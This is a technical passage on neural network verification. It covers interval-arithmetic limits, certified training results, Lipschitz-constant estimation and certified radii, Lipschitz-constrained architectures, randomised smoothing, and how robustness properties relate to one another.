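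For example, N's first score, y1 = |x| + 0.5, equals 1.5 at both −1 and 1. Any ReLU network that computes this function therefore has some interval strictly inside [−1, 1] on which the range computed by interval arithmetic includes 1.5, although the function stays below 1.5 there. Rewriting N therefore cannot make the computed range of y1 exact on every interval.

From this, Mirman and colleagues derive an impossibility result for classifiers with one input and one output, whose sign gives the class. Their example uses the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1. No feed-forward ReLU network allows interval arithmetic to prove the correct sign on the ball around each point for every radius below 1. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, the output bounds from interval arithmetic would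 then include 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so they could not prove a positive sign there.

This result depends on radii arbitrarily close to 1, where the balls touch. The paper's abstract makes it sound more severe by describing it as a limit on any network that classifies three points. If the specification stops at radius 0.99, the function 1 − |x| has the right sign on all three balls and stays at least 0.01 away from zero. Applying the 2019 theorem with δ = 0.005 then gives a network on which interval arithmetic proves every case.

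Networks with one hidden layer are subject to a stricter limit. Suppose such a network must output labels alternating between −1 and 1 exactly at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. For any α in (0, 1], if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval arithmetic can't prove that the output has the correct sign within distance α of all of them. For α = 0.5, nine points are too many. Each change of direction requires more hidden units, and units that stay active keep widening the computed interval. The limit comes from the proof method, since for any number of points there is a one-hidden-layer network that is robust at every radius below 1.

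Tighter relaxations have limits too. Baader et al. (2023) show that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. For max written as y + ReLU(x − y) on [0, 1]², intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Since max never falls when an input rises, its values at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the exact range.

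### Networks trained to have tight intervals

If precision depends on the weights, a network can be trained to have tight intervals. Interval-based certified training computes a lower bound on each margin over the ball around a training image and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from these bounds. Surprisingly, plain intervals work better for this than tighter linear bounds. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to tighter bounds making the optimisation problem discontinuous and harder to solve.

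Training on intervals alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so newer methods also use adversarial attacks. SABR computes intervals over a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss on adversarial examples. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the second term with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. None of these losses is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, which come from a separate verifier after training.

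The table gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last two rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which used a wider search for good training settings.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | TinyImageNet, L∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
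| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At radius 8/255, the newer methods improve on plain IBP's certified accuracy by about half a percentage point. SortNet, a design with a built-in Lipschitz limit, reaches 40.4% at that radius. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP originally trailed AD-CERT by about half a point, but better settings improved it by 3 points and put it ahead. Small differences between methods may therefore reflect how much effort went into tuning. The retuned figures are too high because the search for settings used the test images, as is common in this research. When the same team chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results at 2/255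 were worse for every method.

Training for tight intervals makes some proofs possible that otherwise would not be. AD-CERT's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 resisted a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The student resisted the attacks on 68.4% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 65.1%. Ten images are too few to support the "approximately 0%" that Melis and colleagues report for the teacher, but the difference between teacher and student is still very large.

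For networks trained this way, more elaborate bounds may add little. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests text models against synonym substitution. On two interval-trained versions of Mamba, a model that processes a text word by word, plain intervals certified 46% and 51% of cases. CROWN-IBP, which computes linear bounds on top of intervals, certified 9% on both. On three versions of another architecture, plain intervals certified 44%, 50.5% and 38.5%, while CROWN-IBP certified 21.5%, 48% and 25%. It makes sense to run plain intervals first and use slower methods only for the cases that intervals fail to certify, as the retuning study did during its search.

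## Limiting how fast the output can change with a Lipschitz property

A box around the outputs limits their values but not how quickly they change with the input. Two steering networks may both keep the angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead, while one turns gradually as the car drifts and the other swings from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right when one pixel changes. A Lipschitz property rules out the sudden swing by limiting the ratio of output change to input change.

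### All pairs of inputs, or only pairs with the reference input

Huang and colleagues define the Lipschitz constant of f on a region η as the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs in η:

Lips(f, η) = sup ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖, for x₁ ≠ x₂ in η.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. A specification requires Lips(f, η) ≤ K for a chosen limit K.

An anchored Lipschitz bound covers fewer pairs, because one of the two inputs is always the reference input x̂:

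‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ K‖x − x̂‖ for every x in η.

The anchored constant can be much smaller than the constant over all pairs. Consider g(x) = ReLU(10x − 9) on [−1, 1], with 0 as the reference input. The anchored constant is 1, because g(0) = 0 and the ratio g(x)/|x| is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1. The constant over all pairs is 10, because the output rises from 0 to 1 as x increases from 0.9 to 1.

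Suppose g must stay below 0.5 near 0. The anchored constant proves this for every x within 0.5 of 0, but the constant over all pairs proves it only within 0.05. The function first reaches 0.5 at x = 0.95. An anchored bound is therefore better for a property of one reference input, but it is wrong for a controller that must respond smoothly wherever it operates, because the bound at 0 allows the steep climb after 0.9. With 0.9 as the reference input, the anchored constant would be 10.

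### One network, several constants

A constant means little until its author also names the norms, the part of the output and the region. The survey's formula has plain absolute-value bars around the difference in outputs, which leaves the output norm open when f gives several scores. For N, the choice matters:

| Part of N's output | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| y1 alone, or y2 alone | 1 |
| both scores, L∞ norm | 1 |
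| both scores, L2 norm | √2 |
| both scores, L1 norm | 2 |
| margin y1 − y2 | 2 |

These values are the same on [−1, 1] and on the entire number line. The margin's constant comes from negative inputs, where the margin is 0.5 − 2x.

The Lipschitz constant depends just as much on the input norm. The earlier example of a score that adds up 784 pixels, each with weight 0.01, has constant 0.01 for L1 changes, 0.28 for L2 changes and 7.84 for L∞ changes. As Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, measuring the input change in the p-norm requires measuring the gradient in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L∞ changes, this means adding up the absolute weights.

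On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant of a single output score equals its largest gradient norm. They can differ on a region made of separate pieces, such as the two boxes of ACAS Xu property 6. For example, a function that is 0 on [−2, −1] and 1 on [1, 2] has zero gradient on both intervals, but its Lipschitz constant over all pairs of points is 0.5.

A *global* constant holds for all inputs, while a *local* one holds only on a stated region. N's margin has global constant 2, but it doesn't change on [0, 2], so its local constant there is 0.

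### From a constant to a certified radius

The main use of a Lipschitz constant is to prove local robustness. Let l be the winning class, j any other class and δ a change to the input.

1. The lead f_l − f_j changes by the change in score l minus the change in score j.
2. By Hölder's inequality, that difference is at most 2^(1/q) times the p-norm of the change in the whole output vector.
3. The change in the output vector is at most L‖δ‖, where L is the network's constant with the p-norm for both inputs and outputs.

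The margin can therefore fall by at most 2^(1/q)·L·‖δ‖, and the decision cannot change while

‖δ‖ < margin / (L · 2^(1/q)).

The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L∞. Under L∞, the winning score can fall by L‖δ‖ while a rival score rises by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by 2L‖δ‖. Under L1, the two changes can total at most L‖δ‖, so the gap can shrink by only that much.

At x = 0, N has a margin of 0.5. With the L2 constant √2, the certified radius is 0.5/(√2·√2) = 0.25. The L1 and L∞ constants also give a radius of 0.25.

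Brau and colleagues state the theorem with ≤ instead of <, which makes the guarantee slightly too strong. If class 1 has score −x and class 2 has score x, then L is √2 and the margin at x = 1 is 2, so the radius is 1. At x = 0, exactly that distance away, the scores tie, and a classifier that breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class switches to class 1.

A verifier that has a Lipschitz constant for each difference f_l − f_j can skip the factor 2^(1/q). It divides each difference at the input by its constant and takes the smallest result as the certified radius. This helps when scores rise and fall together. If the scores are 10x + 1 and 10x, the vector constant is about 14.1 and the radius certified from it is only 0.05. But the difference is always 1, so its constant is 0 and the decision never changes. The class that limits the radius need not be the runner-up. A class that trails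 by 2 with a constant of 4 limits the radius to 0.5, while one that trails by 1 with a constant of 1 limits it only to 1.

This smallest result is a lower bound on the size of an adversarial change, because every smaller change is safe, although *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) introduces it as an upper bound.

If the Lipschitz constant holds only within distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the formula's result. For N at x = 1, the margin's Lipschitz constant within distance 1 is 0, so the formula gives no limit and the certified radius is 1, whereas the global constant would give 0.25.

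Neither the margin nor the constant alone shows how robust a classifier is. Dividing all of N's scores by 100 divides both the margin and the constant by 100, so the radius stays at 0.25. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

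### Why N's certificate is so small

N chooses class 1 for every input, so its true radius at x = 0 is unlimited. The certificates fall far short of this:

| Constant used | Value | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| product of layer norms | 2 | 0.177 |
| exact L2 constant of the output vector | √2 | 0.25 |
| exact constant of the margin | 2 | 0.25 |

The first row uses the simplest estimate, which multiplies the layers' constants. N's first layer turns x into (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The last layer also stretches vectors by √2, and ReLU has constant 1, so the product is 2. But ReLU replaces any negative entry of (x, −x) with 0, so the vector that reaches the last layer has length |x|, not √2·|x|, and the true constant is √2. The product is too large because it combines the maximum stretch of every layer, and the layers do not all reach their maximum on the same input.

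The gap between 0.25 and "unlimited" has a different cause, and a better estimate of the constant would not close it. The margin changes at speed 2 as x moves left from 0, but it rises. A Lipschitz constant bounds the speed of change but not its direction, so the certificate has to allow for an equally fast fall. Bounding the slope separately on each side of 0 closes the gap. The slope is 0 on the right and −2 on the left, so the margin stays constant as x moves right from 0 and rises as x moves left. Splitting the region helps here for the same reason that it helped interval arithmetic.

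### Estimating the constant of a trained network

For L2, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The usual way to compute it is power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true value from below, as Brau and colleagues warn, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an upper-bound estimate. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true value is 2, and power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Stopping at 1.58 would make the certified radius 26% too large. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of one vector, approaches the true value from above, so it is safe to stop early.

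Even with exact norms, the product becomes very loose in deep networks. Luo and colleagues show that when the layers' directions of greatest stretch are random and unrelated, a refined bound is smaller than the product by a factor of about 3.14 for every layer after the first, or about 97 for five layers. Trained layers are not random, so the figure is only a guide. The product is also loose for networks with skip connections, in which each block adds its output to its input. If a block has constant 1 before the addition, its bound after the addition is 1 + 1 = 2, and 20 such blocks in a row have a bound of more than a million.

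Several methods can give a tighter bound than the product. SeqLip accounts for how closely the direction in which one layer stretches most aligns with that of the next. LipSDP describes each activation function by the range of its slopes and solves a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Neither improves on 2 for N, since both allow the two ReLUs to be active at once. Fast-Lip first bounds the hidden units on the region to determine which ReLUs cannot switch there. On [0.1, 1], these bounds would show that only h1 is active.

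CLEVER samples gradients near the reference input and uses statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest. It is fast enough for big networks but provides no proof, and Zhou and colleagues note that it can underestimate the constant significantly. For example, the steep part of the function g covers 5% of [−1, 1], so ten random samples all miss it 60% of the time. When that happens, all ten sampled slopes are zero, and no statistical formula can recover the true slope of 10 from them. An underestimate is the dangerous error for a certificate because it makes the radius too large.

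Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can approximate it well in general. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute exact L1 and L∞ constants on a region, but only for small networks. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods are either scalable or validated, but not both. They count LipMIP as validated but object that it uses floating-point arithmetic. Their algorithm uses arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic and rounds outwards, so rounding errors can only make the bound larger.

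ReLU has no slope at 0, which is a problem for exact methods too. If a program sets the slope there to 1 and applies the chain rule to N at x = 0, it gets a slope of 2 for y2. If it sets the slope to 0, it gets 0. The correct slope is 1, since y2 = x. Allowing every slope from 0 to 1 is safe but still gives a maximum of 2. Zhou and colleagues prove their algorithm complete only for ReLU networks in "general position", which roughly means that units don't switch at the same place by coincidence, as both of N's units do at 0.

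### Layers built to have constant 1

Finding a trained network's Lipschitz constant is hard, so many researchers fix it before training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a single forward pass gives both the decision and its certified radius.

Rescaling a finished network does not increase its certified radius. If we divide both of N's weight matrices by √2 and halve the bias, the product of norms becomes 1, but the margin at 0 falls to 0.25 and the certified radius is still 0.177. It helps instead to use layers for which the product is a tight bound. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, are the natural choice because they preserve the length of every vector, so no layer stretches a vector that another has shrunk.

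Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- *In the loss.* Parseval networks add a penalty for weight matrices that are not orthogonal. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is only approximately 1.
- *In the layer.* The program trains free parameters and converts them into a suitable matrix. For example, it can subtract a matrix's transpose from the matrix and take the matrix exponential, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. The conversion runs at every training step.
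- *In the optimiser.* The weights start out orthogonal, and each update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices.

The activation function also has to preserve length, and ReLU does not. A ReLU network whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot compute |x|, only a flatter version. N has this problem because its first score is |x| + 0.5. We can rebuild N with a first layer that turns x into (x, x), an activation that takes the absolute value of the first entry only, and a last layer that adds 0.5 to that entry. This computes the same function, but the layer norms are now √2 and 1. Their product, √2, is the exact Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius rises from 0.177 to 0.25.

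*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this kind of activation, by default on three quarters of the channels, and its optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal. Convolutions are the standard way to combine neighbouring pixels, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution which treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

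A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes certified radii quick to compute, but the training loss has to make them large. To certify an L2 radius ε, the margin must exceed √2·ε, so a typical loss penalises any image whose margin is smaller. Some methods instead add an "abstain" class that has the highest score whenever the margin is too small.

### Why attention has no global constant

This scheme doesn't work for the transformers behind today's language models, because their central operation, dot-product attention, has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token in a sequence with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

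A sequence of three single-number tokens, 0, a and −a, shows the problem when all the layer's own weights are 1. The first token's products with the three tokens are all 0, so the tokens count equally and their average is 0. If the first token changes to a small number t, the products become t², ta and −ta. This moves weight from −a to a, and the average becomes about (2a² + 1)t/3. The output therefore changes 67 times as fast as the input when a = 10 and 6,667 times as fast when a = 100, and no constant bounds this ratio for every a.

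If the size of the tokens is limited, the slope is too, so attention does have a Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. Luo and colleagues explain the lack of a global constant by noting that the known upper bounds grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence, but those bounds might just be loose, so the slope is better evidence. For sequences of a fixed length, only the size of the input matters.

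Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on valid images, but a useful bound on it is hard to find. Luo and colleagues quote a bound that contains the factor n(n + 1)(‖x‖ + δ)², where n is the number of tokens and δ is the radius of the ball. With 64 tokens and ‖x‖ + δ = 10, this factor is 416,000, without counting the layer's weights. Replacing the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them gives attention a global constant for each sequence length, but the constant grows with the length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

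Text also needs a different measure of input change. One method counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced and limits the output change per edit, so its certified radius is a number of edits.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. All figures are percentages, and the radii are L2 distances. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both models were also trained on synthetic images.

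| Dataset | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

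LipNeXt is also much larger than BRONet, with 512 million parameters against 68 million on the CIFAR datasets. Extra data helps as well. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

These methods long performed poorly on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. At radius 36/255, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters certifies 41.2% of test images and has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Hu and colleagues report a 3-point improvement over earlier work, but their own results include a BRONet model with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, that reaches 40.7%. The progress is clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% and the earlier LiResNet 14.2%. The LipNeXt model used at radius 1 was trained separately and has an ordinary accuracy of only 41.0%.

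The best model also depends on the radius. Among models trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, a 2022 design called AOL certifies 49.0% at 108/255, while the better of two LipNeXt models certifies 45.9%. At 36/255, the same LipNeXt model does better, certifying 71.2% against AOL's 64.0%.

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an L2 change of 36/255 could alter one of them by 36 levels or all of them by 0.65 of a level each. The largest L2 ball in the table, with radius 108/255, contains an L∞ ball of radius only 1.95/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% therefore also holds at that L∞ radius, but AD-CERT, which trains networks to have tight intervals, certifies 65.1% at 2/255 without generated images. The interval method is the better choice for small changes to every pixel, but the Lipschitz method is better for L2 changes because AD-CERT's guarantee at an L∞ radius of 2/255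 only covers L2 changes of up to 2/255.

### Randomised smoothing is also a Lipschitz argument

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two approaches as the state of the art for L2 changes: Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Brau and colleagues show that both approaches use the same argument, even though smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its weights.

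Let p(x) be the probability that the underlying network chooses a given class when the input is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let Φ⁻¹ again be the inverse of the normal distribution function. The key theorem is that, for any network, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

A classifier with one input x that chooses class 1 exactly when x > 0 has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input, it chooses class 1 with probability Φ(x/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives x/σ, which has Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

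The certified radius then follows as before. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the top two classes. Each transformed probability changes at a speed of at most 1/σ, so the gap between them closes at a speed of at most 2/σ, and the radius is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes, this equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the formula used earlier for a single vote share. With more classes, using the runner-up's share can give a larger radius. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 70% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.23, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.13.

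N assigns the same class to every noisy copy of an input, so in principle its smoothed version has an unlimited radius. In practice, the number of copies we test limits the radius we can prove. If N assigns class 1 to all 10,000 copies and we accept a 0.1% chance of error, we can conclude only that class 1's true share is at least 99.93%. With σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.80, more than three times the 0.25 from N's exact Lipschitz constant.

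Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable in security-critical systems. They argue that reducing it takes many more noisy copies, but when the vote is unanimous, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. Certificates computed without sampling can also be wrong, because the programs that compute them may contain errors, as Brau and colleagues report of one published certifier.

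A stronger objection to smoothing is the amount of computation it requires. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each takes 100 million runs of the network, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 needs 10,000 runs. Most smoothing experiments therefore use no more than 1,000 test images.

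## Deriving one property from another

A tool may prove one property when the specification requires another. For example, building a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how fast its scores change, but the requirement may be that its predicted class never changes. Huang and colleagues diagram the connections between properties, using an arrow where a simple computation derives one property from another and a dashed arrow where the computation is harder. The arrows don't distinguish computations that always determine whether a property holds from those that can confirm it but never refute it.

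The first table covers the directions in the diagram, for a ball of radius d around a reference input x̂.

| Known | Wanted | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | interval property | yes, after one run of the network | no output is further than L·d from f(x̂) |
| Lipschitz constant L | reachable set | approximately, for one score at a time | many runs of the network narrow down the score's range |
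| reachable set | interval property | yes | its convex hull is one |
| reachable set | local robustness | yes, or else a proof of the opposite | the decision is constant exactly when one class wins at every reachable output |
| interval property | local robustness | sometimes | if class l wins at every point of the convex set, it wins at every output, but if it doesn't, nothing follows |

The second table covers the other seven directions.

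| Known | Wanted | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | local robustness | only with a large enough margin | the scores 0.001 − x and x − 0.001 have constant 1, but the decision flips at 0.001 |
| reachable set | Lipschitz constant | only a lower bound | on [0, 1], x and min(10x, 1) have the same reachable set but constants 1 and 10 |
| interval property | reachable set | no | the convex hull for N contains (1.5, 0), which N never outputs |
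| interval property | Lipschitz constant | no | [0, 1] encloses the outputs of min(kx, 1) for every k > 0 |
| local robustness | reachable set | no | N and a copy with all scores multiplied by 1,000 make the same decisions |
| local robustness | interval property | only an unbounded one | the set where class l wins is convex and contains every output, but its scores can have any size |
| local robustness | Lipschitz constant | no | multiplying N's scores by 1,000 multiplies L by 1,000 |

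### One run of the network gives a box

If each score changes by at most L per unit of input distance, then within distance d of x̂ every score stays within L·d of its value at x̂. An anchored bound is enough, because each input is compared only with x̂.

For N at x̂ = 0, the output is (0.5, 0) and the L∞ constant is 1, so the box for d = 1 is [−0.5, 1.5] × [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gave [0.5, 2.5] × [−1, 1]. Neither box contains the other, but both contain all of N's outputs, so their overlap, [0.5, 1.5] × [−1, 1], does too. In this case, the overlap is the tightest possible box. A tool that has both boxes should always compute their overlap, since this takes almost no time.

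The choice of output norm affects the result. With the L2 constant √2, N's outputs lie in a disc of radius √2 around (0.5, 0). A box around that disc is still a correct enclosure, but its corners lie outside the disc, which weakens a robustness proof. Checking the box can prove that class 1 wins for d up to only 0.177, whereas the certified-radius formula, which uses the disc itself, proves it up to 0.25. With the L∞ constant, both methods give the same result because an L∞ ball of outputs is already a box. Using a separate constant for each score also helps. If a network's outputs are 100x and x, a single constant of 100 gives the second output a range 100 times too wide.

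One recent use of these derivations is to test the verifiers themselves. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes how to build convolutional networks that are robust by construction. Each of D blocks has an L∞ constant of at most λ, with λ < 1, and an optional first stage has constant L_front. The score of the target class is Γ at the reference input and changes with the last block's output through a weight vector w, while all other scores are fixed at 0. The decision then can't change within L∞ distance ε if

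Γ > ‖w‖₁ · L_front · λᴰ · ε.

With ten blocks of constant 0.5, no first stage, ‖w‖₁ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.0098, so Γ = 0.01 is enough. Only one score changes, so the margin has to cover only that change. A verifier that reports a counterexample for such a network must be wrong. These networks complement the planted counterexamples in the annual competition, which catch verifiers that report false proofs.

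### Many runs give the range

A box from one run is often much too wide. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses a Lipschitz constant K and repeated runs to find the true range of a score to within a chosen tolerance. The dashed arrow represents this computation.

Suppose the network has one input and we want the minimum of a score w on an interval. Running the network at a point y gives w(y), and the Lipschitz constant then guarantees that w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y| everywhere else. Drawn as a graph, this lower limit is an upside-down V with its tip at w(y). Several evaluated points give several such shapes, and the highest of them at each x forms a sawtooth that lies below w. The algorithm repeats three steps:

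1. Find the lowest point of the sawtooth. Between neighbouring evaluated points a and b, it has height (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.
2. Run the network at that input, which replaces one deep tooth with two shallower ones.
3. Stop when the lowest tooth is within the tolerance of the smallest score found so far.

The table shows this for N's first score on [−1, 1], using K = 2 although the true constant is 1.

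| Inputs evaluated so far | Proven lower limit | Smallest score found |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

After five runs, the minimum must lie between 0.375 and 0.5. With K = 1, three runs would have given exactly 0.5, so a tight constant reduces the number of runs needed. Applying the same method to −w gives the maximum.

A continuous score on a box takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so for a single score the result is the reachable set, up to the tolerance. For several scores, the result is only the tightest box around the reachable set, which isn't enough to prove that N's decision is safe. Choosing a different function of the outputs solves this. Ruan and colleagues use the largest amount by which any class's score exceeds the reference class's score, and the decision is safe if this amount is never above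 zero. Their formula also compares the reference class with itself, so the maximum can't fall below zero. Without that term, N's value is at most −0.5, and any tolerance smaller than 0.5 is enough to prove the property.

When more than one input varies, the method nests the searches, so each step of the search over the first input requires a complete search over the second, and so on. The total time therefore depends on how many inputs vary, while the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. On six small networks with two inputs, the method took about 5 seconds on average and was 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK, a tool based on integer programming. SHERLOCK's times came from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful computer.

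Ruan and colleagues also analysed seven digit classifiers with up to 19 layers, but let only 8 pixels of each image vary. For one image of a 0, the confidence in "0" stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% whatever values those pixels took. The other classes together therefore never exceeded 25.64%, so the decision was safe. For an image of a 9, another network's confidence in "9" could fall to 1.8%. Extending this analysis to whole images is unrealistic, because even a crude grid with ten values per pixel has 10⁷⁸⁴ points for a full MNIST image, compared with 100 million for 8 pixels, and an adaptive search can avoid only some of them.

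The guarantee also depends on K being a true upper bound, and the paper weakens this in two places. First, its formula for the softmax constant uses the input scores where the derivative uses the output probabilities. When there are two scores, both 0, the formula gives 0, but the slope of each probability with respect to its own score is 0.25. Second, the paper proposes speeding up the search by replacing K with the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. That holds only if the samples eventually cover the whole interval, and the algorithm may stop long before then. As with CLEVER, the samples may all miss a narrow steep part.

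### When standard robustness fixes the class

Under the L∞ norm, standard robustness is an interval property with the box f(x̂) ± δ. A Lipschitz constant L implies this property with δ = L·d.

Under this norm, standard robustness allows each score to change by up to δ, so the margin can shrink by up to 2δ. If the margin at x̂ is larger than 2δ, the class can't change. Otherwise, it may change. For example, with δ = 10 and reference scores of 15 and 0, standard robustness allows another input to have scores of 5 and 10.

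This rule explains part of the disagreement over the two handwritten sevens, where δ was 0.1. The clear seven had a probability of 85%, so its margin was at least 70 percentage points, far above the required 20. The ambiguous seven, at 51%, could have a margin of only 2 points. Casadio and colleagues conclude that standard and classification robustness agree around images that the network classifies with high confidence. But classification robustness does not imply standard robustness, even for the clear seven. If its probability falls from 85% to 60%, the class stays the same, but standard robustness fails because the change exceeds δ.

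A lower limit on one score is weaker still, because another score may be higher. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) gives this as a reason for calling classification robustness the stronger property, whereas Casadio and colleagues' paper calls it the weaker one. Casadio and colleagues' order is right when the scores are probabilities and the threshold is above one half. For raw scores, neither property implies the other. For example, N chooses class 1 everywhere, but its first score at x = 0 is 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.52.

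### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying the weights and biases of N's last layer by 1,000 changes its scores to 1,000|x| + 500 and 1,000x. Class 1 still has the higher score everywhere, but the L∞ constant and the smallest δ for which standard robustness holds on [−1, 1] both rise from 1 to 1,000. The box around the outputs becomes 1,000 times as wide in each direction. The certified radius at 0 remains 0.25, as it does when we divide the scores by 100.

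Local robustness sets no limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for the same reason, measuring robustness by the scores' constant need not reflect the shape of the boundary between classes.

Rescaling in the other direction is more of a problem for specifications. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe that every ordinary feed-forward network has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 that makes exactly the same decisions and is just as easy to attack. Requiring a classifier's constant to be at most 1 therefore rules out no set of decisions, however fragile. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with constant 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random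 labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy. Another of their networks learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve.

The Lipschitz limit becomes useful once the specification also sets a minimum margin, but the margin requirement is what reduces accuracy. Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of Lipschitz-limited networks partly to default settings of the training loss. A small network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after those settings were adjusted.

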